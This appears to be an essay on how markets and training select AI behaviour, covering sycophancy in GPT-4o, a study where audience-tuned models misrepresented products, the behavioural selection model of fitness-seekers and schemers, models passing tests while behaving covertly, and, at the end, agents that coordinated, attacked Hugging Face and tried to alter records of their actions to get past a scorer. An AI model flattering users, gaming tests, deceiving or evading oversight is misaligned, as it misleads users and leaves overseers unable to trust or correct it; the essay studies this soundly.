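The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than they would be on a campus with no TikTok, but they would be $79 worse off if they quit while other students kept using it. Using TikTok is therefore worth $55 to them. Each student has good reason to stay, even without being addicted or mistaken, although the average student would be better off if everyone left.

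The researchers asked students who would rather live without the platform why they still used it. A fear of missing out was mentioned by 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram. Addiction came up in 33% of answers about TikTok and 11% of those about Instagram.

The evidence is stronger for TikTok, where 60% of users would pay for everyone to leave, than for Instagram, where 46% would. Only about half of the users approached agreed to take part (57% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram), and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. The mass departure never took place, because it required two thirds of the students at a university to sign up. When asked which world they would rather live in, only 33% of TikTok users chose one without TikTok, while 57% of Instagram users chose one without Instagram. This question was about the whole world permanently, whereas the departure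 would have covered one campus for four weeks, but the reversal is still a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

However, a similar experiment with navigation apps found that the average user would want to be paid to give them up even if everyone else did too, so the students were not simply hostile to technology. The results may differ because few people use navigation apps to avoid feeling left out.

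A company can profit from this kind of trap. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later summary by Bursztyn and colleagues, points out that a firm can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't have its product. It gives the example of Apple, whose iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue ones. Some teenagers dread the green bubbles and may want an iPhone more because of them, even though the bubbles don't make the phone any better.

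### Wants that sellers create

Fear of missing out is a want that depends on what other people have bought. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that most wants in rich countries similarly depend on production, because people want what their neighbours own and advertisers try to persuade them that they lack something. He called this the dependence effect. If making goods creates the desire for them, he argued, then satisfying that desire is a poor reason to make more. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. We might help him satisfy it, but not if he had raised the demons himself and each purchase stirred them up further.

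Friedrich Hayek answered in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepted that people would not want most things if nobody made them, and thought that innate wants probably went no further than food, shelter and sex. But he argued that this does not make other wants unimportant. People acquire a taste for Jane Austen because novels exist and teachers work to instil it, and hardly anyone would call novels worthless for that reason.

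Hayek also denied that producers can decide what people will want. Each producer tries to, but it competes with all the others, and consumers learn more from each other's experience than from any one seller. In the late 1950s, Ford promoted a new car, the Edsel, with one of the most expensive campaigns of its time, but failed to persuade enough people to buy it and withdrew it within about two years. Milton Friedman later went further than Hayek and argued that Galbraith's claims about the industrial system failed when economists tested them against evidence.

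Hayek is right that the origin of a want doesn't settle its worth. But there can still be something wrong with how a person acquired it, and one way to find out is to ask whether they would keep wanting the thing if they knew how the want arose. Readers who learn that a teacher steered them towards Austen usually go on enjoying her. People who learn how much De Beers spent from the 1930s onwards on linking diamonds with engagement may not mind, or they may feel fooled. If they feel fooled, their purchase was a poor guide to what they wanted.

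Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. His argument against Galbraith rests on facts about sellers in 1961, who broadcast one message to millions of people and competed for their attention with everyone else. A product that talks with each customer for hours and adjusts to the replies has much more opportunity to influence what that customer wants. We would need experiments to learn whether it succeeds, because Hayek's argument can't settle that.

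### Harm to people outside the sale

A purchase can match the buyer's wants perfectly and still hurt someone else. From 1923 American drivers could buy petrol with added lead, which stopped engines from knocking. Everyone who lived near a busy road breathed in the lead, which damages children's brains. Suppose a tank of leaded petrol was worth $2 more to the driver than a tank without lead, and did $5 of damage spread over thousands of people. The driver would still buy it, and the oil company's sales would reflect only the $2 benefit.

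Sen's distinction also matters here. Many drivers would have cared about the danger to their neighbours' children had they known of it, but one driver who gave up leaded petrol would have changed the air very little. People may keep buying something they want banned without being inconsistent, because only a vote or a law lets them choose whether everyone stops using it.

The social media study found harm of this kind too. Students who did not use TikTok would have paid an average of $65 for its users on their campus to quit the app. For Instagram the average was $39, but that comes from only 25 non-users. A company that studies only its own customers would miss these people.

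### When purchases track wants

Selection by purchase tracks wants when the trait that earns a seller more money is one that people would choose on reflection. For any given trait, five questions help to decide whether this is likely:

1. Can buyers tell whether the product has the trait, soon enough to act on what they learn?
2. Does the seller earn money from decisions that buyers make deliberately, or from what they do on impulse?
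3. Can buyers leave without losing touch with other people, and is there a rival to go to that differs in this trait?
4. Would buyers keep their taste for the trait if they knew how they had acquired it?
5. Do the people whom the trait affects take part in the purchase, and can they afford to make their wants count?

A "no" means that good sales are weak evidence that people want the trait, but it doesn't show that they dislike it. Finding out requires other evidence, such as what people will pay to limit their use or whether they would rather everyone stopped.

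A navigation app's accuracy does well on all five questions. Drivers sent to the wrong street find out the same day, they rarely use the app for longer than they meant to, and they can switch to another without losing contact with friends. The app's tendency to send traffic through quiet residential streets does worse, because the people who live there have no say in which app drivers use. TikTok's ability to keep people watching does badly on the second question, and often on the third.

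Users notice within seconds if a chatbot becomes slower, but may never notice if its tax advice becomes worse, so the same monthly payment selects strongly for speed and only weakly for accuracy.

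## How users' choices shape a model's behaviour

A developer can learn little from a monthly payment about which of a chatbot's traits the customer values. Someone who cancels may dislike the answers, the price or the slow replies. Developers therefore also collect people's judgments of individual answers, which affect a model's training much more directly than sales figures do.

### From a comparison to a score

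Preference training usually starts with a prompt and two answers from the model. A rater, who may be a hired worker or an ordinary user, picks the better one. Developers can collect many thousands of these choices, but they need scores for far more answers than people could read. They therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r.

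The usual way to connect these numbers to choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a high score means that people would prefer the answer to others, not that it is good.

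The formula does not include raters' reasons for their choices, so an answer gains as much when a rater picks it because it agrees with him as when he picks it because it is correct. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed a large set of such comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

### From a score to a habit

The developer then has the model write answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained in this way can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If tuning worked perfectly, each answer's new share would be proportional to

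old share × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty.

Tuning a model on raters' choices can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, and the untuned model gives each answer half the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the flattering answer scores 0.41 higher. The effect of this difference depends on β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the untuned model. If β is 1, the tuned model flatters 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer flattery. If β is 0.1, it flatters 98% of the time, so the 40% of raters who prefer candour hardly ever get it.

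In practice, tuning stops short of this limit and combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes signals that assess, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The developer decides how much each signal counts.

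OpenAI also describes how it checks a model between tuning and release. The table includes those checks, public leaderboards and the retirement of models, and shows what each responds to.

| Step | Responds mainly to | How |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons | Approval | Raters pick the answers they prefer, though hired raters also follow the developer's instructions |
| Reward model | Approval | It predicts those choices |
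| Tuning | Approval and the developer's rules | The developer sets the weight of each signal |
| Tests before release | The developer's rules | Staff run test questions and safety checks, and try the model themselves |
| Trials on live users | Approval, and money indirectly | A small group gets the new version, and the company compares their ratings and use with other users' |
| Public leaderboards | Approval, and money indirectly | Volunteers vote, and a high rank attracts customers |
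| Release and pricing | Money and the developer's rules | The developer decides whether the model is safe enough and what to charge |
| Retirement | Money and the developer's rules | An old model takes up servers that a newer one could use |

Money affects this process most directly near the end. Earlier, it mainly gives the developer a reason to care about approval, and a company that needs more users has a reason to give their ratings more weight.

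### Whether customers switch

This reason is stronger if customers can easily switch. The best evidence on whether they switch comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software makers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked the daily use of 249 models there between January and April 2025 and examined what happened when three new ones arrived.

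Use of each new model jumped quickly and levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fell, but use of other companies' models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained many users without an obvious fall in the use of any other model.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to the end of the year and added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The most used model on OpenRouter typically kept its position for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. None of the ten most used models in December had existed ten months earlier, and together they had accounted for only 20% of use four months earlier.

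Customers therefore adopt new models quickly, but a release seldom draws them away from a rival. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes the same pattern in later releases and notes that older models often keep their users even though OpenRouter makes switching very easy. Trying a new model takes time, and a company may have built its software around the old one. The models may also differ in ways that matter to their users.

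On Azure, more than half of firms used only one model in any given month. The share using several rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave over 90% of their use to a single model. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that firms are trying out alternatives rather than relying on several models for different jobs.

Market selection can happen without customers switching companies. Use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion between January and April 2025, so a model could keep all its users and still lose most of its share. The move from one Sonnet model to the next also fits the premise of Cowen's Marginal Revolution post that a satisfied customer buys the same company's next model. But that customer also gets whatever else the developer changed, so in the terms of the Price equation, much of the change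 when customers upgrade comes from redesign rather than selection.

It is also hard to tell which traits customers are choosing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost more than Gemini 2.5 Pro ($3 per million tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60.4%, compared with 72.9%), yet it remained more popular in Fradkin's data. He suggests that Claude may have had qualities the test didn't measure, benefited from its brand, or worked better with coding tools.

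Both studies cover businesses and software makers, who pay for each token. They leave out people who use ChatGPT or similar apps directly, the users most likely to ask a chatbot about their own lives.

### Competing for votes

Customers can compare models on a public leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a user of the site writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, rescaled so that a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

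Hiding the models' names removes the effect of brand, but some developers had another advantage. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the study period. In the researchers' simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several versions of their own on the real site and found that this could improve a developer's ranking even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

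Part of such a gain is luck. If a developer tests ten identical models whose measured scores are each typically off by 10 points, and publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 15 points too high.

Developers can also learn what voters like through private testing. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation and that the public could not get. This version reached second place. The version that Meta released for download ranked around thirtieth when the site added it.

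*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* describes the related risk that models become fitted to the formats and topics popular on the site. The site's operators have published rankings that correct for the length and formatting of answers. Correcting for agreement with the user would be harder, because someone would have to judge whether the user was right.

### The rise and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. It began rolling out another update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained that the model had become overly obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the episode. OpenAI said the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong, and late that night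 it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial by themselves, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

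An invented example shows how a fairly small change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. At 30% it loses by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and tuning starts to push the model towards flattery.

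OpenAI's checks did not stop the update's release. Its release tests covered behaviour in general, but none measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. After withdrawing the update, the company promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

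Nobody outside OpenAI can check this account, and the company called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. But OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that it had overruled its own testers, so that part is more believable. If the account is right, users' approval helped produce the fault and then helped it pass the final test. Users in a trial mostly judge answers one at a time, much as the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model takes one item after another. The public reaction over the following days gave OpenAI information that the trial had not.

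OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025. Users protested, and in response OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Some of the protesters had used GPT-4o as a writing partner, and others described losing a friend.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite further protests. The company said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. That figure understates how many people preferred it, since users of the free service could not choose it. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI also faced lawsuits from families who blamed the model for serious harm, which gave it a reason to withdraw the model regardless of what loyal users wanted.

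The protesters wanted the versions of GPT-4o from before or after the April update, which had lasted only a few days. People can miss a model's warmth without wanting it to agree with everything. OpenAI said that the protesters' feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If so, those models kept some of what the protesters liked about GPT-4o after it was retired.

### What people prefer and what it does to them

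Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how common sycophancy is and whether users generally prefer it, questions that one episode at one company cannot answer. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, was published in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

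One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, yet the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In another test, models read 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

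Both figures show that models often endorse behaviour that people condemn, but neither gives the share of all conversations in which this happens. According to the earlier version of the study, released in October (Cheng et al., 2025), the models had to answer the Reddit posts with only a verdict. A model that guessed at random would also have sided with the writer about half the time. To separate flattery from poor judgment, one would need to know how the same models treat writers whom the forum found blameless. The 47% leaves out neutral and implicit answers, and the typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements.

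The experiments on people are more informative about selection. In the most realistic one, 800 American adults recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and another to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants then rated themselves and the chatbot, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7.

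| Measure | Agreeable version compared with disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | 8% higher |
| Trust in its morality | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

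In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read one reply, either agreeable or disapproving. The effects on judgment were larger. Those who read the agreeable reply rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the rest.

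One of these experiments told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. People trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgment just as much. A warning label on the chatbot would probably not reduce this influence much.

A developer who tuned a model on ratings like these would reward the version that left people less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it attracts users, and that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

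The experiments do not quite establish this. They compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that condemned the user, and had no neutral version because participants often read neutral answers as approval. Some of the 13% difference may reflect a dislike of being condemned. A tactful chatbot that pointed out the other person's side might have done at least as well as the flattering one.

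In the live experiment, nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who became more confident may have been right. The chats also lasted only one session, and participants only said what they would do. Someone who lost a friend after taking a flattering chatbot's advice might stop using the chatbot, although she might not blame it.

### Tuning a model to win customers

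Cheng and colleagues measured what people like, but did not train a model to give them more of it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with simulated audiences. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products listed on Amazon, writing statements for political candidates and posting about news stories on social media. In the sales task, training worked as follows:

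1. The model reads a real product description and writes two sales pitches.
2. Twenty simulated customers, each a copy of GPT-4o-mini playing a different character, comment on the pitches and choose between them.
3. The researchers keep the pitch that most customers preferred and train the model to write more like it.
4. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the customers' comments.

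The researchers told the models to stay truthful. They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories and used GPT-4o to flag false or harmful statements. The table gives the results for text feedback. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Rate before training | Rate after training |
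|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

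El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the election statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts, and both increased. They tested two models for five kinds of problem, and nine of the ten combinations got worse. In one example, the original description of a watch case did not mention the material. The untrained model's version also left it out, but the trained model's version described it as soft and flexible silicone.

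The percentages in the paper's abstract make the effect seem larger and more consistent than it was. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase in Llama's rate from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with increases in populism and disinformation measured in Qwen.

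Two cases show that deception was neither sufficient nor necessary for success. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, but its sales barely rose. Llama won more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation. The study mainly compared trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change may have come from further training of any kind rather than from the customers' choices. Training a model on pitches picked at random would help separate these effects, much as removing agents at random did in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

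Simulated customers may not choose as people do, so the researchers also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly the same share as the simulated customers did. This is good evidence that the gain in sales was real. It does not show that people preferred the false claims, because most of the trained model's pitches contained none.

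The simulation also ended at the sale. A real buyer would open the parcel, find that the case was not silicone and perhaps return it. A seller who made the false claim would then lose out to competitors, though only after a delay. Voters and readers of social media posts are less likely to discover that they have been misled, so the results for those tasks may apply better outside the simulation.

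### Customers who check

Programmers can often check what they are buying by running the code. When Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, programming made up nearly half of recent use, and people used models close to the most capable available for it. Role-play accounted for about 15%, and people used much less capable models for it.

Businesses also seem willing to pay for capability. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the 2026 journal version of the study, that the price of a given level of capability fell roughly a thousandfold. Customers moved to better models rather than cutting their bills, and the earlier version found that the average price they paid per token stayed about the same. On a scale that combines tests of subjects such as coding and science, the score of the typical model in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according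 to a passage from the journal version that asator reproduces in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, yet never reached 30% of use.

Customers who spend a lot on code put real pressure on models to be accurate. That pressure probably does little to stop a model from flattering someone who asks about a quarrel with her sister. The model can tell her she was right all along and still write correct code, so the customers who pay for the code have no reason to object.

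By their own measures, developers have also reduced sycophancy. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said that the share of sycophantic replies in tests designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6%. It acknowledged that such reductions can sometimes make users less satisfied. Because these figures come from OpenAI's own test, they cannot be compared directly with Cheng and colleagues' results. The October 2025 version of their study covered 11 models, including GPT-5, tested between March and August of that year. Developers have since replaced most of the models described in the paper, which appeared in *Science* in 2026, so outsiders would need to repeat its tests on current models to learn whether sycophancy has declined.

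OpenAI's reduction in sycophancy met commercial resistance almost at once, when users objected to GPT-5 in August 2025. The company responded by making the model warmer, and said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. That is plausible, because warmth and agreement are separate traits. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied the two independently, agreement changed people's judgment of their own conduct, but a friendly tone made no significant difference. A developer could therefore give users much of the warmth they ask for without telling them they are right when they are not.

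## From selected behaviour to goals

A developer can reduce a model's flattery and keep its warmth because both show in its answers. Goals, the outcomes that a system pursues across situations, are harder to adjust. Very different goals can lead to the same answers in every situation that a buyer or tester has seen. Customers and developers select on behaviour, so they cannot directly favour one of these goals over another.

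The table compares three invented assistants. One aims at the user's benefit, one at high ratings and one at staying in use.

| Situation | Aims at the user's benefit | Aims at high ratings | Aims at staying in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer asks for help with a bug | Fixes it | Fixes it | Fixes it |
| A user shows it a weak business plan and hopes for praise | Points out the weakness | Praises the plan | Praises the plan |
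| The developer asks it to test its own replacement | Tests it properly | Tests it properly if someone will rate the work | May invent faults |

The programmer learns nothing about which assistant she has. A user who recognises the praise as flattery can reject two of the three assistants, but most people never see a model test its replacement.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from a simple game, in which an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which earned the same score as seeking the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it.

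### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to predict which motives training will favour. Its unit is the "cognitive pattern", anything inside an AI that drives its actions. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others according to the actions they produce. To rank a motive, one asks what it would make the AI do during training, and how far those actions would cause training to keep the motive, so that it still influences the AI after release.

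Mallen's follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that rank highly:

- Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something close to it, such as a high score.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal and seek selection because it will give them the power to pursue that goal.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower aims that happened to pay off in training, such as flattering users or writing code that passes only the test cases.

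The assistant that aims at ratings is a fitness-seeker. So is the one that aims to stay in use, unless it wants to stay for some further purpose, in which case it is a schemer. The assistant that aims to benefit the user ranks below the other two whenever the scoring is faulty, because it passes up points that they take.

The model therefore predicts that faulty scoring will weaken the motive developers want. It cannot predict the replacement from behaviour alone, because fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges can all behave the same way during training. Which motive replaces the intended one depends on priors, meaning how readily training produces each motive before selection acts on them.

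In an invented example, three aims start with different shares of influence over a model's behaviour: benefiting the user, getting high ratings and staying in use. Faulty ratings give the last two a 1% advantage over the first in each round of training.

| Rounds of training | User's benefit | High ratings | Staying in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 71.2% | 21.6% | 7.2% |
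| 600 | 11.1% | 66.7% | 22.2% |

High ratings remain three times as influential as staying in use, because training does not distinguish between them. If the ratings were never wrong and the three aims always produced the same answers, the shares would not change, and the user's benefit would keep its 98% only because it started with that share.

Many different long-term goals could lead a model to scheme, which is a reason to give schemers a higher prior probability. But scheming takes extra reasoning, which is a reason to expect something simpler. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) instead suggest that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend adding good AI characters to the text, since on this view much depends on what sort it contains.

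Mallen's follow-up also acknowledges that its model leaves out the effects of an AI system reflecting on its own motives, which the post says might be the dominant cause of those motives. This omission and the uncertainty about priors make the model more useful for explaining why good behaviour is weak evidence about motives than for predicting what a particular system wants.

The differences would matter most in new situations. A capable fitness-seeker might find unforeseen ways to raise its score, including interfering with the people who set it. A kludge that fits its training tasks would be less likely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. A developer who sees a model cheat on a test knows that something is wrong, but not which of these problems the model has.

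### What comes along with a selected trait

Selection can also change traits that nobody is selecting for. The best-known example from breeding is an experiment on silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959 and Lyudmila Trut continued after his death. Experimenters offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, and bred only the foxes that reacted most calmly. By the tenth generation, according to Trut, 18% of pups belonged to an "elite" class that whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs. Some foxes also had patches of white fur, floppy ears or curled tails, which the experimenters had not selected for.

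Many accounts treated these changes as proof that tameness brings a set of other traits with it. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that Belyaev's foxes descended from Canadian farm foxes, which people had been breeding since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from those farms show foxes with spotted coats and foxes at ease with people decades before the experiment. Trut and colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes were much less tame than theirs. The criticism weakens the claim that selection for tameness changed the foxes' coats and ears, but not the evidence that it changed their behaviour.

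The experimenters selected on behaviour alone, as AI developers do, but they seem to have changed more than behaviour, since the tame foxes also had lower levels of stress hormones. A fox doesn't know it is being tested, so almost the only way it can pass is to be less afraid. An AI model that can reason about tests could also pass by behaving well just for the test.

Pilgrim and colleagues found a clearer case of linked traits in their simulated market, where charging for tokens also lowered accuracy. The two traits went together even in the control runs without selection, so the link came from the underlying language model, not the market. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. Such a takeover also spreads the rest of the founder's prompt, useful or not. The surviving agents' behaviour looks selfish, although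 none of them was trying to profit.

Links between traits can be harmful or helpful. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report the opposite effect. They rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas covered in training. The improvement also held up when testers tried to undo it. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers need not anticipate every situation, but the tests measured behaviour rather than goals.

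### Passing the test

The computer scientist Charles Ofria saw programs far simpler than a language model evolve to defeat a test of their behaviour. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, includes his account. Ofria was studying digital organisms, self-copying programs like those in Tierra, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

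The population still evolved to copy itself faster. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and multiplied quickly outside it. Ofria then gave the test the same kind of random inputs as the main environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria finally stopped the increase in speed by tracking each lineage in the main environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

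These organisms had no goals and could not have understood that they were being tested. Deleting every organism that failed was enough to favour variants that behaved differently in the test than elsewhere.

Rare failures can escape a test without any such evolution. Müller and colleagues call the evaluation of complex AI systems "phenotypic", a biologist's term for judging organisms by their outward traits. A simple calculation shows why they worry about it. If a system fails with probability f on each occasion, the chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is

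(1 − f)ⁿ

A model that fails on 3 in 10,000 requests has about a 5% chance of passing all of 10,000 tests. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore rule out higher failure rates with reasonable confidence, but not lower ones. If the model handles a million requests a day, it could still fail on almost 300 of them. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

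OpenAI's work on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, shows both problems. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that teaching OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules before acting cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, though some serious failures remained. At the new rate, 100 tests would have about a 67% chance of revealing no covert actions. Part of the improvement may have come from models noticing that they were being tested, and OpenAI says elsewhere that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests.

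### Imitation or a goal?

Boudry attributes most deception by language models to their training text, and argues that a truly Darwinian explanation would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Something like that happened among Ofria's organisms, which had no human writing to imitate, unlike a chatbot in a scenario about a rogue AI.

In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) also attributes reports of self-preservation in AI models to imitation. He argues that today's models have no primary goal of their own and contain goals "as a river contains water", since each user brings a different one. This describes ordinary chatbot use well, but an agent that works for days on one task has time to pursue its assigned goal in ways its user never intended.

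Imitation explains where a behaviour came from, but not whether it amounts to a goal. A model that plays a character resisting replacement only when the prompt reads like a thriller has a habit of telling stories. If it also resists in ordinary office settings, using whatever means are available, it has a goal in the sense used here, even if it first learned the behaviour from fiction. Tests that vary the setting but keep the stakes the same can help distinguish these cases.

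Boudry's example of chess programs fits the behavioural selection model rather well, because chess doesn't reward a program for wanting to stay switched on. The example is less reassuring about agents that are rewarded in training for getting past obstacles, because wanting access or resources can help them earn that reward.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had been training on such tasks before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and prove it by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200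 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. They could already produce the answers, because, according to Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title, they had developed a universal cheat for the flags within four hours. But they had read about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days looking for a way round this check, and some tried to alter the records of their actions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that these efforts did not improve the agents' scores.

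The agents mostly discussed impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. When a task has a legitimate solution, an agent that wants to solve it and an agent that wants the score may behave the same way. They differ when the task is impossible, because only the agent that wants the score has a reason to continue after finding that the task cannot be done.

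Market selection is a poor explanation for the agents' conduct. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no customer had chosen it. Customers may have influenced it indirectly, since they value agents that keep working on difficult problems, and the same persistence made these agents more dangerous. Blind selection explains even less, because although messages spread from one agent to another, the agents did not produce altered descendants that competed to survive.

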